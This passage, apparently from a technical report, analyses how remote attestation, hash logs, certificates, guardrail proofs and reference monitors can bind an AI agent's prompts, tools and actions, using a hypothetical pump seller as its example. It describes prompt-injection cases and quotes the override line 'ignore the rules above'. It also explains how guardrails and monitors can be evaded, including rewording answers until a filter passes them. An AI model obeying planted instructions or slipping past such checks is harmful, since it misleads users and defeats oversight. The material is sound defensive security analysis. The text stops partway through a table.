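Hess and colleagues describe how an insider might exploit this. The boot loader checks the files it loads against expected 32-byte hashes. A developer swaps in a version that compares only the first four bytes. This version behaves normally in ordinary tests, and Meta approves its measurement along with other, legitimate changes. Four bytes have only $2^{32}$ possible values, or about 4.3 billion, so the developer can generate variants of a malicious file until one has a hash that passes the check. The same search would be infeasible if the boot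 loader compared all 32 bytes, which have $2^{256}$ possible values.

In this scenario, the launch measurement is correct and matches the published reference value, but the measured program has a flaw that lets in an unmeasured file. Meta's public log of hashes ensures that clients accept only images Meta has registered there. A reviewer still has to find the flaw in a compiled program.

Meta has since automated its builds and now tracks the version and hash of every outside component, which makes it harder for one employee to slip in a change. However, the images were still not fully reproducible at the last review, so outsiders who read the published source could not confirm that it produced the running image. The pump buyer would be in the same position if the seller published its source code but not a build that gives the same hash every time. The buyer would have to take the word of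 the seller, or of an auditor with inside access, that the running code was built from the published source.

### What the second review added

NCC Group spent 115 person-days on its review in the first half of 2025, about twice the effort of Trail of Bits. Bakos Lang and colleagues reported 21 findings. By the end, Meta had fixed 16, left one unfixed because of planned development, and accepted the risk of the other four.

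Both teams noticed that the app did not check the firmware version against AMD's certificate. They also found that an attacker could keep using an old image with known vulnerabilities, because the signed proof that the image was in the public log never expired. Trail of Bits rated this informational, while NCC Group listed it among its three most notable findings.

In another of those three, the virtual machine activated any network interface that the hypervisor gave it, which created a channel for private data to leave. None of Trail of Bits' 28 findings covers this, even though that team had examined the host's other devices and ports in detail. Two skilled teams with access to the source code reported different problems, so a seller probably shouldn't assume that one audit finds everything.

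The reviews also differed in scope. Trail of Bits excluded prompt injection, in which text in the model's input acts as an instruction. NCC Group read the system prompts and judged them fit for purpose. But it reported that one participant in a conversation could plant text that might leak other people's messages through a web address in the summary. An agent reads far more outside text than a summarizer does. A buyer should check whether the auditors examined the model's inputs or only the system running the model.

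The two teams largely agreed on transparency. Bakos Lang and colleagues concluded that full verification would require every file and program to be open source and covered by attestation, with reproducible builds.

### Reusing a measurement with another configuration

Even a reproducible image can be insecure if it accepts any configuration. *SinClave* (Gregor, Krahn and colleagues, 2023) showed that an attacker can run a genuine program with a malicious configuration to steal secrets intended for the same program with a legitimate one. The paper demonstrated this on two frameworks for running ordinary software in enclaves, the protected programs in Intel SGX.

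In SCONE, one of these frameworks, every Python application runs in the same enclave and has the same measurement. The user's script and secrets arrive later from a verifier, which sends them only after checking a quote. The attack works as follows:

1. The attacker starts the genuine Python enclave with a script of their own. The script asks the processor for reports containing whatever report data the attacker chooses.
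2. The attacker runs an ordinary program, outside any enclave, that contacts the user's verifier and requests the user's configuration.
3. The verifier asks for a quote. The attacker gets one from the enclave, with a hash of the outside program's TLS key in the report data.
4. The measurement and the key both match, so the verifier sends the user's secrets to the attacker.

The malicious script took 33 lines of Python and 76 lines of C. The attack on the other framework, SGX-LKL, succeeded even though the user supplied a nonce, because the attacker could put the nonce in the report data too. Transport binding and freshness both rely on the measured code to fill in the report data correctly, and an enclave that runs arbitrary scripts cannot guarantee that.

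One simple remedy is for the measured program to record in the report data whether it has already received a configuration, but the attacker controls the report data. Another is to put the whole configuration in the measured image. This would work, but it would expose any secrets in the configuration to the host.

Gregor and colleagues instead make each enclave usable only once. Before the enclave starts, the host adds one more page of memory, containing a unique token from the verifier and the verifier's cryptographic identity. Because the processor hashes this page with the rest, every enclave gets its own measurement:

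$$m = \mathrm{Finish}(\mathrm{Update}(h,\ \text{page}))$$

Here $h$ is the hash state after hashing the shared program but before the final step. The verifier stores $h$, so it can compute the expected $m$ in 32 microseconds without hashing the program again.

The enclave accepts a configuration only from the verifier named on its page, and the verifier accepts each token only once. To load a malicious script, an attacker would have to replace the user's verifier with a different one on that page. This would change the measurement, and the user's verifier would reject it.

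Fetching the extra page adds about 26 milliseconds to each start. In three tests with real applications, the design added 1.03% to the running time of a simple Python program, 2.49% for image classification and 13.2% for training a neural network. Gregor and colleagues call these overheads negligible, though 13.2% seems like a lot for a long training job. The verifier must also be online whenever an enclave starts and must hold the key that signs enclaves.

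They argue that AMD's and Intel's confidential virtual machines have a similar weakness whenever they load data or libraries from the host after startup, and that the single-use design could extend to those machines. Their measurements cover only SGX.

In the pump sale, the design helps the seller more than the buyer. If a seller rents a machine from a dishonest cloud provider, the provider can no longer obtain the seller's prompt and keys by this route. But if the seller runs the verifier, the seller still decides which prompt the agent receives. The buyer benefits only if the page names a verifier that the buyer has reason to trust with that decision.

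### An inventory for the seller's agent

Suppose the seller runs an open model on its own GPU in an AMD virtual machine and has adopted the fixes described above. The GPU should be listed as a separate input, because Hess and colleagues found that Meta's machines switched on the GPU's protected mode without verifying its attestation, so a fake device could have posed as a protected GPU and recorded the data. Meta now checks the attestation before the main service starts.

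The clock needs a line too, since the host supplies the time. So does the chip's firmware, which only the buyer's software can check.

These faults are hard to notice from outside because the quote still verifies in each case. The last column gives an example for each component of what could go wrong while the buyer's software reports success.

| Component | Class | Check | What can go wrong while the quote still verifies |
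|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware, boot loader, kernel and command line | Measured | Buyer compares the launch measurement with a reference value | The published image contains a backdoor that nobody outside can find |
| Main file system, with the harness and tool definitions | Validated | Kernel compares each disk block with a measured hash | The harness has a bug that skips the price check |
| Hardware description tables | Validated | Boot loader compares them with a measured hash | If the check is missing, a fake device reads the buyer's specification |
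| Environment variables | Validated | Fixed names and restricted characters | A permitted value points to a fake warehouse server |
| Network interfaces and other devices | Validated | Kernel activates only those on a measured list | If the list is too broad, the specification leaves through an extra interface |
| GPU | Validated | Startup code verifies the GPU's attestation | If startup continues after a failure, a fake GPU records the specification |
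| Model weights | Validated | Startup code compares them with a measured hash | The genuine model still gives a false answer |
| System prompt | Untrusted | None | The prompt tells the agent to deny the seal defect |
| Price list | Untrusted | Harness checks only the format | The seller loads higher prices for this buyer |
| Defect bulletins | Untrusted | None | The seller deletes the bulletin about the seal |
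| Stock lookup | Untrusted | Harness checks only that the reply is a number | The warehouse system reports 620 pumps when it has 200 |
| Memory | Untrusted | None | An earlier customer has planted a false record |
| Clock | Untrusted | None | An expired price list appears to be current |
| Chip and its firmware | Outside the image | Buyer checks AMD's certificate and the minimum version | If the buyer skips this, old firmware can sign a false measurement |

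## Bringing prompts, policies and data sources under attestation

The inventory leaves the seller's system prompt, price list and defect bulletins untrusted. The seller can change that by binding each item, which means placing its hash somewhere the buyer's evidence covers and having measured code refuse to use any version with a different hash. The honest and dishonest pump sellers have so far produced identical attestation quotes, but binding their prompts would distinguish them because the prompts have different hashes. A buyer who sees only the hashes would learn that the prompts differ, but not which one belongs to the honest seller.

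### Five places for a hash

| Place | Who can change the value | What an update costs | What the verifier must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch image | Whoever builds the image | A new build, a new reference value and a restart | How to rebuild the image, or whose word to take for its hash |
| Configuration field set at launch | The host, once per launch | A restart with the same image | Which configurations are acceptable, and that measured code compares the delivered one with the field |
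| Runtime register | Software inside the TEE, by adding entries | One more entry, or a restart to clear old ones | The list of entries, the acceptable hashes, and which measured code adds them |
| Report data | The running program, at every quote | Almost nothing | The exact format, and that measured code hashes what it really uses |
| Public log | The publisher, by adding entries | One submission to the log | The log's public key, and that measured code refuses anything not in the log |

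A public log sits outside the TEE, so an entry alone can't show what a machine is running. It must be combined with one of the other four places, so that the quote ties a hash to the machine and the log shows that the publisher made that hash public.

The launch image suits code and rules that rarely change. If the seller put its prompt in the image, correcting one comma would change the launch measurement, and every buyer would need a new reference value. The host could also read the prompt.

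A configuration field can bring a policy under attestation without rebuilding the virtual machine image. AMD SEV-SNP calls this field HOST_DATA, and Intel TDX calls it MRCONFIGID. Red Hat gives their sizes as 32 and 48 bytes, enough for one SHA-256 or SHA-384 hash, respectively. According to Edgeless Systems, the hypervisor sets HOST_DATA, and the processor copies it into the attestation quote without interpreting it. Slides from a talk at FOSDEM, a conference for open-source developers, give the reason for using a separate field, which is that virtual machine images are generic while policies are specific to a workload.

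Kata Containers, an open-source project that runs containers inside virtual machines, uses the field for a policy on what the host may ask the machine to do. Edgeless Systems describes how this works in Contrast:

1. The customer generates a policy and gives the Contrast Coordinator, which acts as the verifier, a list of permitted policies.
2. The host starts the virtual machine with the policy's hash in the configuration field.
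3. The host delivers the policy itself to the Kata agent, an ordinary program inside the machine.
4. The Kata agent hashes the policy and compares the result with the field.
5. The Coordinator checks that the field in the quote holds a permitted hash, and only then issues a certificate to the workload.

The last two steps are both needed because the host controls both the field and the policy's delivery. Without the Coordinator's check, the host could deliver a malicious policy and put its hash in the field. Without the Kata agent's check, the host could put a permitted hash in the field and deliver a different policy.

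A newer format, initdata, extends the method from one policy to a set of files. According to Red Hat's *Chapter 2. Deploying confidential containers on bare metal*, initdata removes the need to build a custom image for each workload. The seller could put its prompt, tool list and guardrail rules in initdata and change them with a restart. A secret prompt would have to be delivered another way, because initdata is included in the workload's definition, which the host can read.

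A correct hash gives little protection if the policy itself is weak. Red Hat's *Chapter 3. Configure* warns customers not to use the default Kata policy in production. It says they must at least disable the request that lets a cluster administrator run commands inside the container and read its data.

Policies can also leave gaps. An older version of the Contrast documentation from Edgeless Systems listed several:

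- The host could omit a container entirely. If the seller's guardrail ran in its own container, the agent might start without it.
- Environment variables could be missing.
- Contrast did not check the integrity of mounted ConfigMaps, the files that Kubernetes (a system for running containers) uses for settings. Developers often deliver prompts this way.

Edgeless Systems' newer documentation lists ConfigMaps among the resources its tool takes into account when generating a policy. A seller who relies on this should still change a mounted prompt and see whether the machine accepts it.

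### A register worked by hand

A runtime register can cover several items that arrive one after another. Each time, the new value is

$$R_{\text{new}} = H(R_{\text{old}} \,\|\, H(\text{item}))$$

Real hashes are too long to compute by hand, so this example uses a two-digit toy hash. The hash of a text is the sum of its letters' positions in the alphabet (a = 1, z = 26), reduced to the remainder after dividing by 97. The hash of two joined numbers is the remainder when they are read as one four-digit number and divided by 97.

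| Item | Text | Sum of letters | Toy hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected prompt | mention all known defects | 254 | 60 |
| Changed prompt | mention no known defects | 258 | 64 |
| Policy | block unlisted prices | 217 | 23 |
| Tool list | stock, price, send offer | 211 | 17 |

The register starts at 00, and the seller's harness adds the prompt, the policy and the tool list in that order:

| Step | With the expected prompt | With the changed prompt |
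|---|---|---|
| Add the prompt | 0060 → 60 | 0064 → 64 |
| Add the policy | 6023 → 09 | 6423 → 21 |
| Add the tool list | 0917 → 44 | 2117 → 80 |

If the dishonest seller loads the changed prompt, the hardware signs a quote containing the register value 80. The seller also sends an unsigned log of the entries, and the buyer's software replays it.

If the seller sends a false log of 60, 23 and 17, the replay ends at 44, but the quote contains 80, so the buyer rejects the log. If the seller sends the true log of 64, 23 and 17, the replay ends at 80 and the buyer accepts the log as accurate. The software then compares each entry with its reference value and finds 64 where it expected 60. The policy and the tool list match, so only the prompt has changed. To find the changed word, the buyer needs the text of the prompt, which it can check by hashing.

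The seller might try to repair the register by adding more entries. This is easy with the toy hash. An item whose hash is 95 brings the register back to 44, since 8095 leaves a remainder of 44, and the false log then passes. With SHA-384, finding such an item would take around $2^{384}$ attempts.

The calculation shows which hashes the software added, but the buyer must still examine the code that added them. That code must hash each item before the model reads it and pass the model the same bytes it hashed. It should also include each item's role in the hash, for example by putting "system prompt:" in front of the text. Otherwise the seller could swap two files' roles undetected, as an insider could have done with Meta's prompt folder.

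Finally, a register doesn't record which program added an entry. If the seller can run its own privileged code inside the TEE, that code can add 60 for a prompt the agent never loads. A register is therefore useful only for an agent whose measured code keeps control of the machine.

### MITRE's controls for AI workloads

*A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments* (Spina, Warner and colleagues, 2026) proposes what to bind to an AI system's attestation. MITRE, a US nonprofit research organization, published this public review draft in May 2026 with two companies, Fr0ntierX and Invary. The draft sorts evidence into layers for the platform, the image and the running system, and places four AI controls in the image layer.

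Model weight files can exceed 100 GB, so hashing them all at startup would take a long time. The draft instead relies on authenticated encryption, in which decryption fails if anyone has altered the encrypted file. The machine has to decrypt the weights anyway, so the integrity check adds little time. A key service releases the decryption key only after the machine has passed attestation.

Spina and colleagues consider this equivalent to hashing. That is true for the owner of the weights, but not for the pump buyer. Successful decryption shows that the file came from someone who holds the key, and the seller could encrypt a different model with the same key. The draft also recommends recording a digest of the weights as evidence, which the buyer would need.

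A **model manifest** is a list of a model's weights, tokenizer and configuration, signed by the model's publisher. Checking it reveals, for example, a genuine model paired with the wrong tokenizer. The signature shows who published the model, but not how the model behaves.

The operator signs a manifest of the databases and document collections that the agent may retrieve from. If the agent connects to a source that isn't on the manifest, the monitoring software flags the connection.

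The system hashes the guardrail configuration (prompts, filter rules and safety policies) as it loads it. The draft recommends keeping these in separate files. If they were in the program's source code, the container's digest would cover them, but a verifier could not tell a changed safety rule from any other code change.

The retrieval manifest may list either a database's address or a hash of a document collection. If it lists an address, the check confirms only that the agent connects to that address, so the seller could register its defect database, delete the bulletin about the shaft seal, and still pass. The check also wouldn't detect a false document that an outsider planted in the database.

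A hash of the documents would reveal the deletion to a buyer who had the earlier hash. But the hash would also change with every legitimate new bulletin, so somebody would have to sign a new manifest each time. It also wouldn't show whether the collection was complete or accurate when the operator signed it.

In Spina and colleagues' design, the platform's vendor sets the reference values for the kernel, the operating system and the monitoring software. Customers cannot override these values, which prevents a dishonest employee of the customer from approving a modified kernel. The application's operator sets the values for its own containers.

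In the pump sale, the operator is the seller. The buyer would be an end user in the draft's terms, who sees the hardware's report and an overall verdict but not the container digests. A verdict of PASS would therefore mean only that the seller's prompt matches the one the seller declared. The dishonest seller's prompt would pass too, and to detect it the buyer would need to get the hash and compare it with one from somebody else.

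The component that produces the verdict also needs to be bound, because with the wrong settings it could sign a false PASS. The draft recommends including a hash of the component's policy in the evidence.

The draft places prompt injection and the poisoning of training data out of scope, on the grounds that they act on the application or its data and not on the infrastructure. It also excludes:

- denial of service;
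- side channels that nobody has patched yet;
- bugs in the workload itself;
- physical attacks on the chip;
- "data-only" attacks, which change data without changing the program's control flow, such as setting a flag that makes a user an administrator.

The last exclusion matters most for agents, because a sentence planted in a product sheet is a data-only attack that can redirect the agent while every hash in the image layer still matches.

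### Meta's artifact log and package loader

Private Processing binds prompts and models with a public log. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp Overview* (2025), in the version of October 2026, calls each item that the service loads an artifact. An artifact reaches a WhatsApp user's session as follows:

1. Meta sends the artifact's digest to Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that runs the log.
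2. Cloudflare adds the digest and returns a signed proof with a timestamp and a number that increases by one with each signature.
3. When a virtual machine starts, the host puts the artifact and its proof in a shared folder.
4. The package loader, a program in the machine's measured file system, hashes the artifact and checks the result against its manifest and the proof. It loads the artifact only if both checks succeed.
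5. When a client connects, another measured program gathers the proofs, the client's nonce and AMD's certificates into a bundle. It puts a digest of the bundle in the report data, along with a digest of the connection's public key.
6. The WhatsApp app checks the quote, the bundle and every proof before sending any messages.

Meta therefore uses three of the five places. The launch image identifies the package loader, the report data ties the session to the artifacts, and the log makes the artifacts' digests public. Meta can update a prompt or a container without rebuilding the base image. To prevent the application container from changing after the check, Meta has the machine load it only once, at startup, and require a reset to load a different version.

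The log has a separate section, or namespace, for each kind of artifact, including models, containers, revocation lists and a list of trending topics. The app accepts a proof only from the expected namespace, so Meta could not pass off a logged prompt as a logged program.

Prompts also have a namespace in Meta's log, but the log contains only their digests. Meta releases its programs to eligible researchers but classifies system prompts and models as private and keeps them internal. Researchers can therefore see when Meta logged a new prompt, but they can't read it.

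This is still useful. With a similar log, the unauthorized change to Grok's prompt in May 2025 could have taken effect only after somebody logged the new prompt's digest, which would have left a timestamped record outside xAI's control. The log would not have revealed the new prompt's text.

Meta acknowledges that Cloudflare's log does not use a Merkle tree, which would cover all the entries with a single short hash and let outsiders check that the operator has not removed or altered any. Users therefore depend more heavily on Cloudflare to keep the log complete and show everyone the same entries.

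At the time of the two security audits, proofs from the log never expired. They now expire after weeks for the base image and months for models. Meta also publishes a list of revoked artifacts every three hours, and each list's signature expires after 24 hours.

Checking an expiry date requires a clock that the host can't adjust. Meta's machines get an authenticated timestamp over the network when they start, then count elapsed time with a processor feature that the hypervisor can't influence. If the pump seller did the same, it could change the clock's label in its inventory from untrusted to validated.

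The log does not cover web search. When a question needs current information, the model writes a search query of up to 100 characters, and Meta's ordinary servers pass it to a search engine. The results then enter the model's context from outside the TEE. Users can see the query and the sources, but no proof covers the text of the results.

Meta argues that prompt injection cannot expose data to outsiders, because features built on Private Processing do not share data with anyone else. That argument applies better to a summarizer than to a service that sends out search queries. It would not work for the seller's agent, whose job is to send offers to other companies.

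### Credentials that name an agent's tools

Many agents can now find and connect to new tools while they run, using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface between agents and tools. A typical credential identifies the agent's key or its program, so it remains valid after the agent gains a tool. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) calls this silent capability escalation. For example, an agent certified to write and test code might install a web browser from a plugin marketplace.

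Zhou's solution is to put the agent's declared capabilities in its certificate. The certificate names the model's provider and version, and includes a hash of the tool list:

$$H^{\text{cert}} = \text{SHA-256}(\text{canonical}(\{(\text{id}_i, \text{version}_i, h_i, P_i)\}))$$

Here $h_i$ is a hash of tool $i$'s source code and $P_i$ is its set of permissions. The function "canonical" puts the list in a fixed order and format, so that the same tools always give the same hash. When the agent requests access to something, the verifier makes four checks:

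1. The certificate leads back to a trusted issuer through valid signatures, and no agent has given another agent more authority than it has itself.
2. The hash of the agent's current tool list equals $H^{\text{cert}}$.
3. The agent's trust level is high enough for the request.
4. Nobody has revoked the certificate.

Adding, removing or changing a tool makes the second check fail until an authorized person or organization issues a new certificate. Zhou estimates that an agent with ten tools and weekly updates would need about 520 certificate operations a year, each taking less than 100 microseconds.

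Zhou tested the design on a research assistant made of five agents that made real calls to Anthropic's Claude models. The checks and record-keeping added about 10 milliseconds to a run of about 60 seconds, or less than 0.02%. In 90 normal runs with 630 tool calls, the system raised no false alarms.

It also detected all seven staged attacks, while two baselines, the OAuth login standard and ordinary activity traces, detected none. The certificates caught five, including an added tool, a tool with altered code, and a model that didn't match the certificate. A tamper-evident record of interactions caught the sixth, and rerunning the model caught the seventh.

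These results show that the checks work on the attacks they were designed for. The comparison with the baselines is less informative, because neither was designed to track an agent's tools. Nine further attacks were unit tests, which Zhou describes as testing whether the algorithms are correct, not whether they resist real attackers.

The certificates have several gaps that a pump buyer should know about:

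- For closed-source tools, $h_i$ covers only the public description. The provider can change the code behind it without changing the hash.
- A certificate may accept a range of versions, such as any 2.x release of a search tool, to avoid frequent reissuing.
- If the list includes a tool that runs arbitrary code, the certificate records this correctly, but the agent can then do almost anything.
- Zhou assumes that the organizations issuing certificates are honest.
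- The agent itself recomputes the hash of its tools at run time, so a compromised agent could present the old list. A TEE can help here if measured code computes the hash and puts it in the report data.

The certificate also deliberately omits context. Zhou separates capabilities, which determine what an agent can do, from context, which determines what it chooses to do. Conversation history and memory do not affect the hash, and the certificate has no field for a system prompt. The honest and dishonest pump sellers use the same model and tools, so they would have the same capability hash. The buyer would learn that each agent can look up stock and send offers, but would have to get the prompt's hash from somewhere else.

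### Secret prompts and inspectable prompts

A seller may have good reasons to keep its prompt secret. The prompt might contain the lowest price the agent may accept, or sales methods that took months to develop. Attackers can also use a published prompt to plan a prompt injection.

A buyer who has only the hash of a secret prompt can check whether it matches another prompt, such as the one the agent used last week or the one other customers are getting. This makes it harder for the seller to prepare a special prompt for one buyer. But the buyer can't detect a dishonest prompt that every customer gets, because all the hashes match.

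A plain hash can also reveal more than the seller intends. Suppose the buyer knows the seller's template and is missing only the lowest price, a whole number below 10,000. The buyer can hash the prompt with every possible price in well under a second and see which hash matches. To prevent this, the seller should hash the prompt together with a long, secret random value.

Publishing the prompt lets the buyer read it and compute its hash. If the quote covers that hash, the buyer knows that the agent is using the published text. Readers of Grok's published prompts could not confirm this. The buyer still can't be sure how the model will respond to the prompt, but would notice an instruction never to mention defects.

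The seller could also publish part of the prompt and keep the rest secret. But the model reads both parts as one text, so a secret line such as "ignore the rules above" could cancel the published promises. A split works better if the secret part holds only values in a fixed format, such as a number for the lowest price, and measured code rejects anything else.

A buyer who can't read the prompt needs someone else to read it. An auditor can inspect it in confidence and sign a statement containing its hash, which the buyer can compare with the hash in the quote. NCC Group, for instance, read Meta's prompts during its review. The auditor's statement applies only to that exact text, so the seller needs a new review after changing even one word. For certificates, Zhou proposes a cryptographic method that lets an agent prove its model is on an approved list without revealing which model it uses.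 Verifying the proof takes 13.8 milliseconds, about 142 times as long as the basic check. The method works for structured fields such as a model's name, but no comparable proof exists for whether a prompt is honest.

### Fixed hashes and signed updates

A verifier can accept one particular hash or any item with a valid signature from a certain key. Signatures are more convenient for items that change often. With hashes, a seller who issues a new price list every morning would have to send every buyer a new reference value, and buyers would have to keep that value up to date.

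The buyer's choice determines the set of possible inputs, $U$. If the buyer accepts one hash, $U$ contains only inputs with that exact prompt. If the buyer accepts a signing key, $U$ contains inputs with any prompt that the key's holder has signed or will sign, so an invariant has to hold for all of them, including prompts that nobody has written yet.

So the buyer's protection depends on who holds the key. If the dishonest pump seller holds it, the seller can sign "never mention defects" and pass the check. The signature then protects the seller from a dishonest cloud provider but doesn't protect the buyer from the seller. If an independent auditor holds the key, the buyer relies on the auditor to review every update and keep the key safe.

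The WhatsApp app contains Cloudflare's public key and accepts artifacts with valid proofs. Cloudflare's signature confirms only that Meta logged an artifact's digest. Like a signing key, the log doesn't show that anybody reviewed the artifact. A harmful prompt would pass if Meta logged it first, though its digest would remain in the log for a later investigation.

A dishonest host can also exploit old signatures. Suppose the seller signs a prompt, discovers that it leaks specifications to the sales staff, and signs a corrected one. The first signature is still valid, so the host could load the old prompt. The measured code should enforce a minimum version number or an expiry date, and the buyer should check that it does.

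Most sellers would use more than one method. In the pump sale, the buyer could reasonably insist on fixed hashes for the harness, the system prompt and the tool list, and accept the seller's signature on the daily price list. The seller sets its own prices, and a signed list is good evidence if it later denies having offered a price. For defect bulletins, a signature from the pump's manufacturer would be better than the seller's, if they are separate companies. The manufacturer could number the bulletins and sign the complete list each week. Measured code could then block answers about defects when a bulletin is missing or the list is out of date.

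## Tying responses and actions to their inputs and rules

Suppose the pump seller has bound its system prompt, tool list and guardrail rules, so the buyer knows what the agent loaded. The buyer's agent asks whether the pump has any known defects, and the seller's agent replies that there are none on record. The buyer might want to establish three different claims about this exchange:

| Claim | In this exchange | Evidence that would support it |
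|---|---|---|
| The input was received | The measured program got this question, in these words | A signed hash that covers the question and the answer |
| The rule was applied | The program ran the declared check on the answer before releasing it | Measured code that cannot release an answer any other way |
| The content is true | The pump has no known defects | Something from outside the program, such as the manufacturer's bulletins |

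Any of these can hold without the others. For example, a guardrail can check a false answer and let it through, and an agent with no guardrail can give a true answer.

Evidence for the first two claims has to come from the agent while it runs. Measured code can apply a declared rule to each response and sign the result, or commit to a record of the whole run so that nobody can edit it later.

### A public guardrail around a private agent

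Jin and colleagues designed proof-of-guardrail for people who use somebody else's agent and have only the developer's word that a guardrail is running. The developer might have skipped or misconfigured it, and users can't look, because the agent's prompts are private. If $x$ is the user's question, $A$ the private agent and $g$ the public guardrail, the developer promises the response $r = g(x, A)$. The proof works as follows:

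1. The enclave starts with a public wrapper program that contains the guardrail and its settings, so the launch measurement covers both.
2. The wrapper loads the private agent.
3. For each question, the wrapper runs the agent and applies the guardrail to its inputs, tool calls and outputs.
4. The wrapper puts $\mathrm{Hash}(x, r)$ in the report data and requests a quote.
5. The user hashes the question they sent and the answer they received, and compares the result with the quote. They also compare the measurement with one computed from the public code.

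The third step works only if the agent cannot bypass the guardrail. The test system used OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can run tools and talk to people on messaging platforms. When the enclave started, it launched a small local server and set it as the only language model OpenClaw could call. The server forwarded requests to the real model and applied the guardrail to everything that passed through. To make the guardrail easier to run, Jin and colleagues turned off streaming, which shows users an answer while the model is still writing it. They note that guardrails designed for streaming would also work with their system.

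If the seller changes the buyer's question on the way to the enclave, or the answer on the way back, the buyer's hash won't match the quote. Jin and colleagues altered the response in 100 trials, and verification failed every time. It also failed in every trial where they altered the guardrail code or the quote.

Because a model's answers vary from run to run, a dishonest seller could still cheat without altering anything, by submitting the buyer's question 20 times and forwarding only the answer it likes best. That answer would come with a valid quote. The wrapper could reject repeated questions, but the seller could restart the enclave to clear its memory.

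### A version that leaves out the question

Jin and colleagues also deployed their agent as a bot on the messaging service Telegram. In this version, attestation is a tool that the model can call. The model passes its intended reply to the tool, which hashes the reply and gets a quote. The user can then type a command to see the full document.

The hash in this version covers only $r$, not $x$, so it supports the claim that the guardrail checked the reply, but not that the reply answers the user's question. For example, the seller could ask its own agent about a pump with no faults, keep the reply "There are no defects on record" with its quote, and present both to a buyer asking about the faulty pump. The hash doesn't show which pump the reply is about or when the agent wrote it.

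The buyer could ask the agent to repeat the question and a fresh random number in its reply. It would be safer for the wrapper to hash the question, along with any earlier messages the question depends on, as PAL\*M does for chat sessions. For example, "Does it have any defects?" is unclear without the message that says what "it" is.

The user also has to compare the message in the chat with the text the quote covers. The quote covers whatever the model passed to the attestation tool, which could be different from the message.

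### What the proof costs

The experiments used two guardrails. Llama Guard 3 is a language model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. Loki is a fact-checking tool that picks out the claims in a text and searches the web for evidence on each. Jin and colleagues measured average times inside the enclave and on an ordinary machine:

| Task | In the enclave | Without a TEE | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
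| Llama Guard 3 check | 547 ms | 421 ms | 30% |
| Writing the response in that test | 2,828 ms | 2,050 ms | 38% |
| Loki fact check | 20,408 ms | 15,964 ms | 28% |
| Writing the response in that test | 2,408 ms | 1,930 ms | 25% |

The increases come from encryption and from the proxies that connect the enclave to the network. These percentages are rough because individual times varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 1,663 ms for the 2,828 ms figure. Producing a quote took another 98 ms, and verifying it took the user 5 ms.

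The enclave also needs a bigger machine, because its whole runtime, including a Linux kernel, has to fit in memory. The machine cost \$0.192 an hour, 18.5 times the \$0.0104 for an ordinary one that can run OpenClaw. Over a 30-day month, that is about \$138 instead of \$7.50. The difference would be negligible for a company selling industrial pumps but might matter to somebody running a free bot.

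### Why a guardrail proof is not a safety proof

Jin and colleagues warn against interpreting or advertising proof-of-guardrail as proof of safety, partly because guardrails make mistakes. In their tests, Llama Guard 3 caught only 54% of the unsafe texts, and 41% of the texts it flagged were safe. Loki caught 81% of the false statements but rejected 39% of the true ones.

A dishonest developer can get harmful answers past the guardrail more often than these averages suggest. The guardrail has to be public for the proof to work, so the developer can run a private copy and reword a harmful answer until it passes. As a rough guide, if each wording independently had a 46% chance of getting past Llama Guard, the chance that at least one of five passed would be $1 - 0.54^5$, or about 95%. Jin and colleagues describe a financial news agent that jailbreaks its guardrail and then presents a valid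 proof alongside misleading advice.

The guardrail may also check for the wrong thing. A filter for toxic content would pass the sentence "There are no defects on record" because it isn't toxic. Loki would search the web for evidence and find none if the seller had never published the bulletin about the shaft seal. The buyer would then have a valid proof that the real guardrail had checked the statement, even though the statement was false.

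Jin and colleagues therefore recommend that verifiers insist on best-practice guardrails. They expect researchers and developers to decide which guardrails qualify by testing them with benchmarks and deliberate attacks, because most users won't evaluate a guardrail themselves.

Where the guardrail runs also matters. In these tests Llama Guard ran on an outside company's servers, so the attestation quote could show that the wrapper consulted that service and acted on its reply, but not which model had produced it. A rule written as ordinary code, such as the check that every offered price is on the loaded list, avoids both this problem and the error rates, because proof that the check ran also proves that the price was on the list.

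### A plan made before outside data arrives

*KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) applies exact rules to an agent's actions. The system is designed for regulatory sandboxes, the supervised test environments that the European Union's AI Act requires member states to set up. Regulators need evidence of what an agent did during its tests, but the company wants to keep its model's weights secret. KNOX therefore runs the agent in an Intel TDX virtual machine and the models on an NVIDIA H100 GPU in protected mode.

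The design divides the agent in two to limit prompt injection. A planner reads only the user's prompt and writes an ordered list of the tool calls the task requires. An executor then carries out the task, which may involve reading web pages and emails written by strangers. A malicious web page may take over the executor, but it can't change the plan, because the planner has already finished.

The planner's output is called the policy manifest:

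$$(p, C, R, \text{stop}) \longmapsto (\mathcal{T}, \Gamma)$$

Here $p$ is the prompt, $C$ lists the permissions that each tool needs, $R$ is the set of applicable regulations, and "stop" is a limit such as a maximum number of attempts. The result is the planned calls $\mathcal{T}$ and a set of rules $\Gamma$. The TEE signs a hash of the inputs and the result, so nobody can later substitute a more permissive policy.

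A program called the reference monitor stands between the executor and the tools. It lets an action through only if the action satisfies every rule that applies to it:

- The tool call must match the plan. If $\alpha$ is the proposed call and $e_j$ is the next planned one, the monitor checks that $H(\alpha) = H(e_j)$. The tool, its arguments and its place in the order must all be the same.
- The action may use only the system calls (requests to the operating system, for example to open a file) that the planned tools need.
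- The run must not have reached a stop condition.
- If the action discloses data, it must comply with the regulations. A language model judges this.

For the last rule, the monitor first reduces the action to five elements: the sender, the recipient, the person the data is about, the type of data, and the terms of the transfer. In one example, a hospital's agent sends a patient's lab results to an insurer for payment. If only the recipient changed, to a marketing company, a different provision of US health privacy law would apply and the verdict would change. The pump seller could write its confidentiality promise using these elements, with the buyer's specification as the data and the sales staff as a forbidden recipient.

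This design protects the person who wrote the prompt from outside text, but it doesn't protect other people from that person. If the dishonest seller tells the planner to plan a reply that denies all defects, the monitor will make sure the agent sends exactly that reply. The buyer would need to read the prompt as well as the evidence that the agent followed it.

### A hash chain by hand

The monitor records each event in the run, including the actions it blocks. It hashes the content of event $i$ to get $m_i$, and then extends a chain:

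$$c_i = H(c_{i-1} \,\|\, seq_i \,\|\, m_i), \qquad c_0 = H(\emptyset)$$

The counter $seq_i$ goes up by one with each event, and $\emptyset$ is the empty string. The final value $c_N$ depends on every event and on their order.

The toy hash used earlier for the runtime register, which takes the remainder after dividing by 97, shows how this works. Suppose a product sheet contains a planted instruction to email the buyer's specification to the sales staff. The executor tries to obey, and the monitor blocks the email.

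| Event | Sum of letters | $m_i$ | Joined number | $c_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
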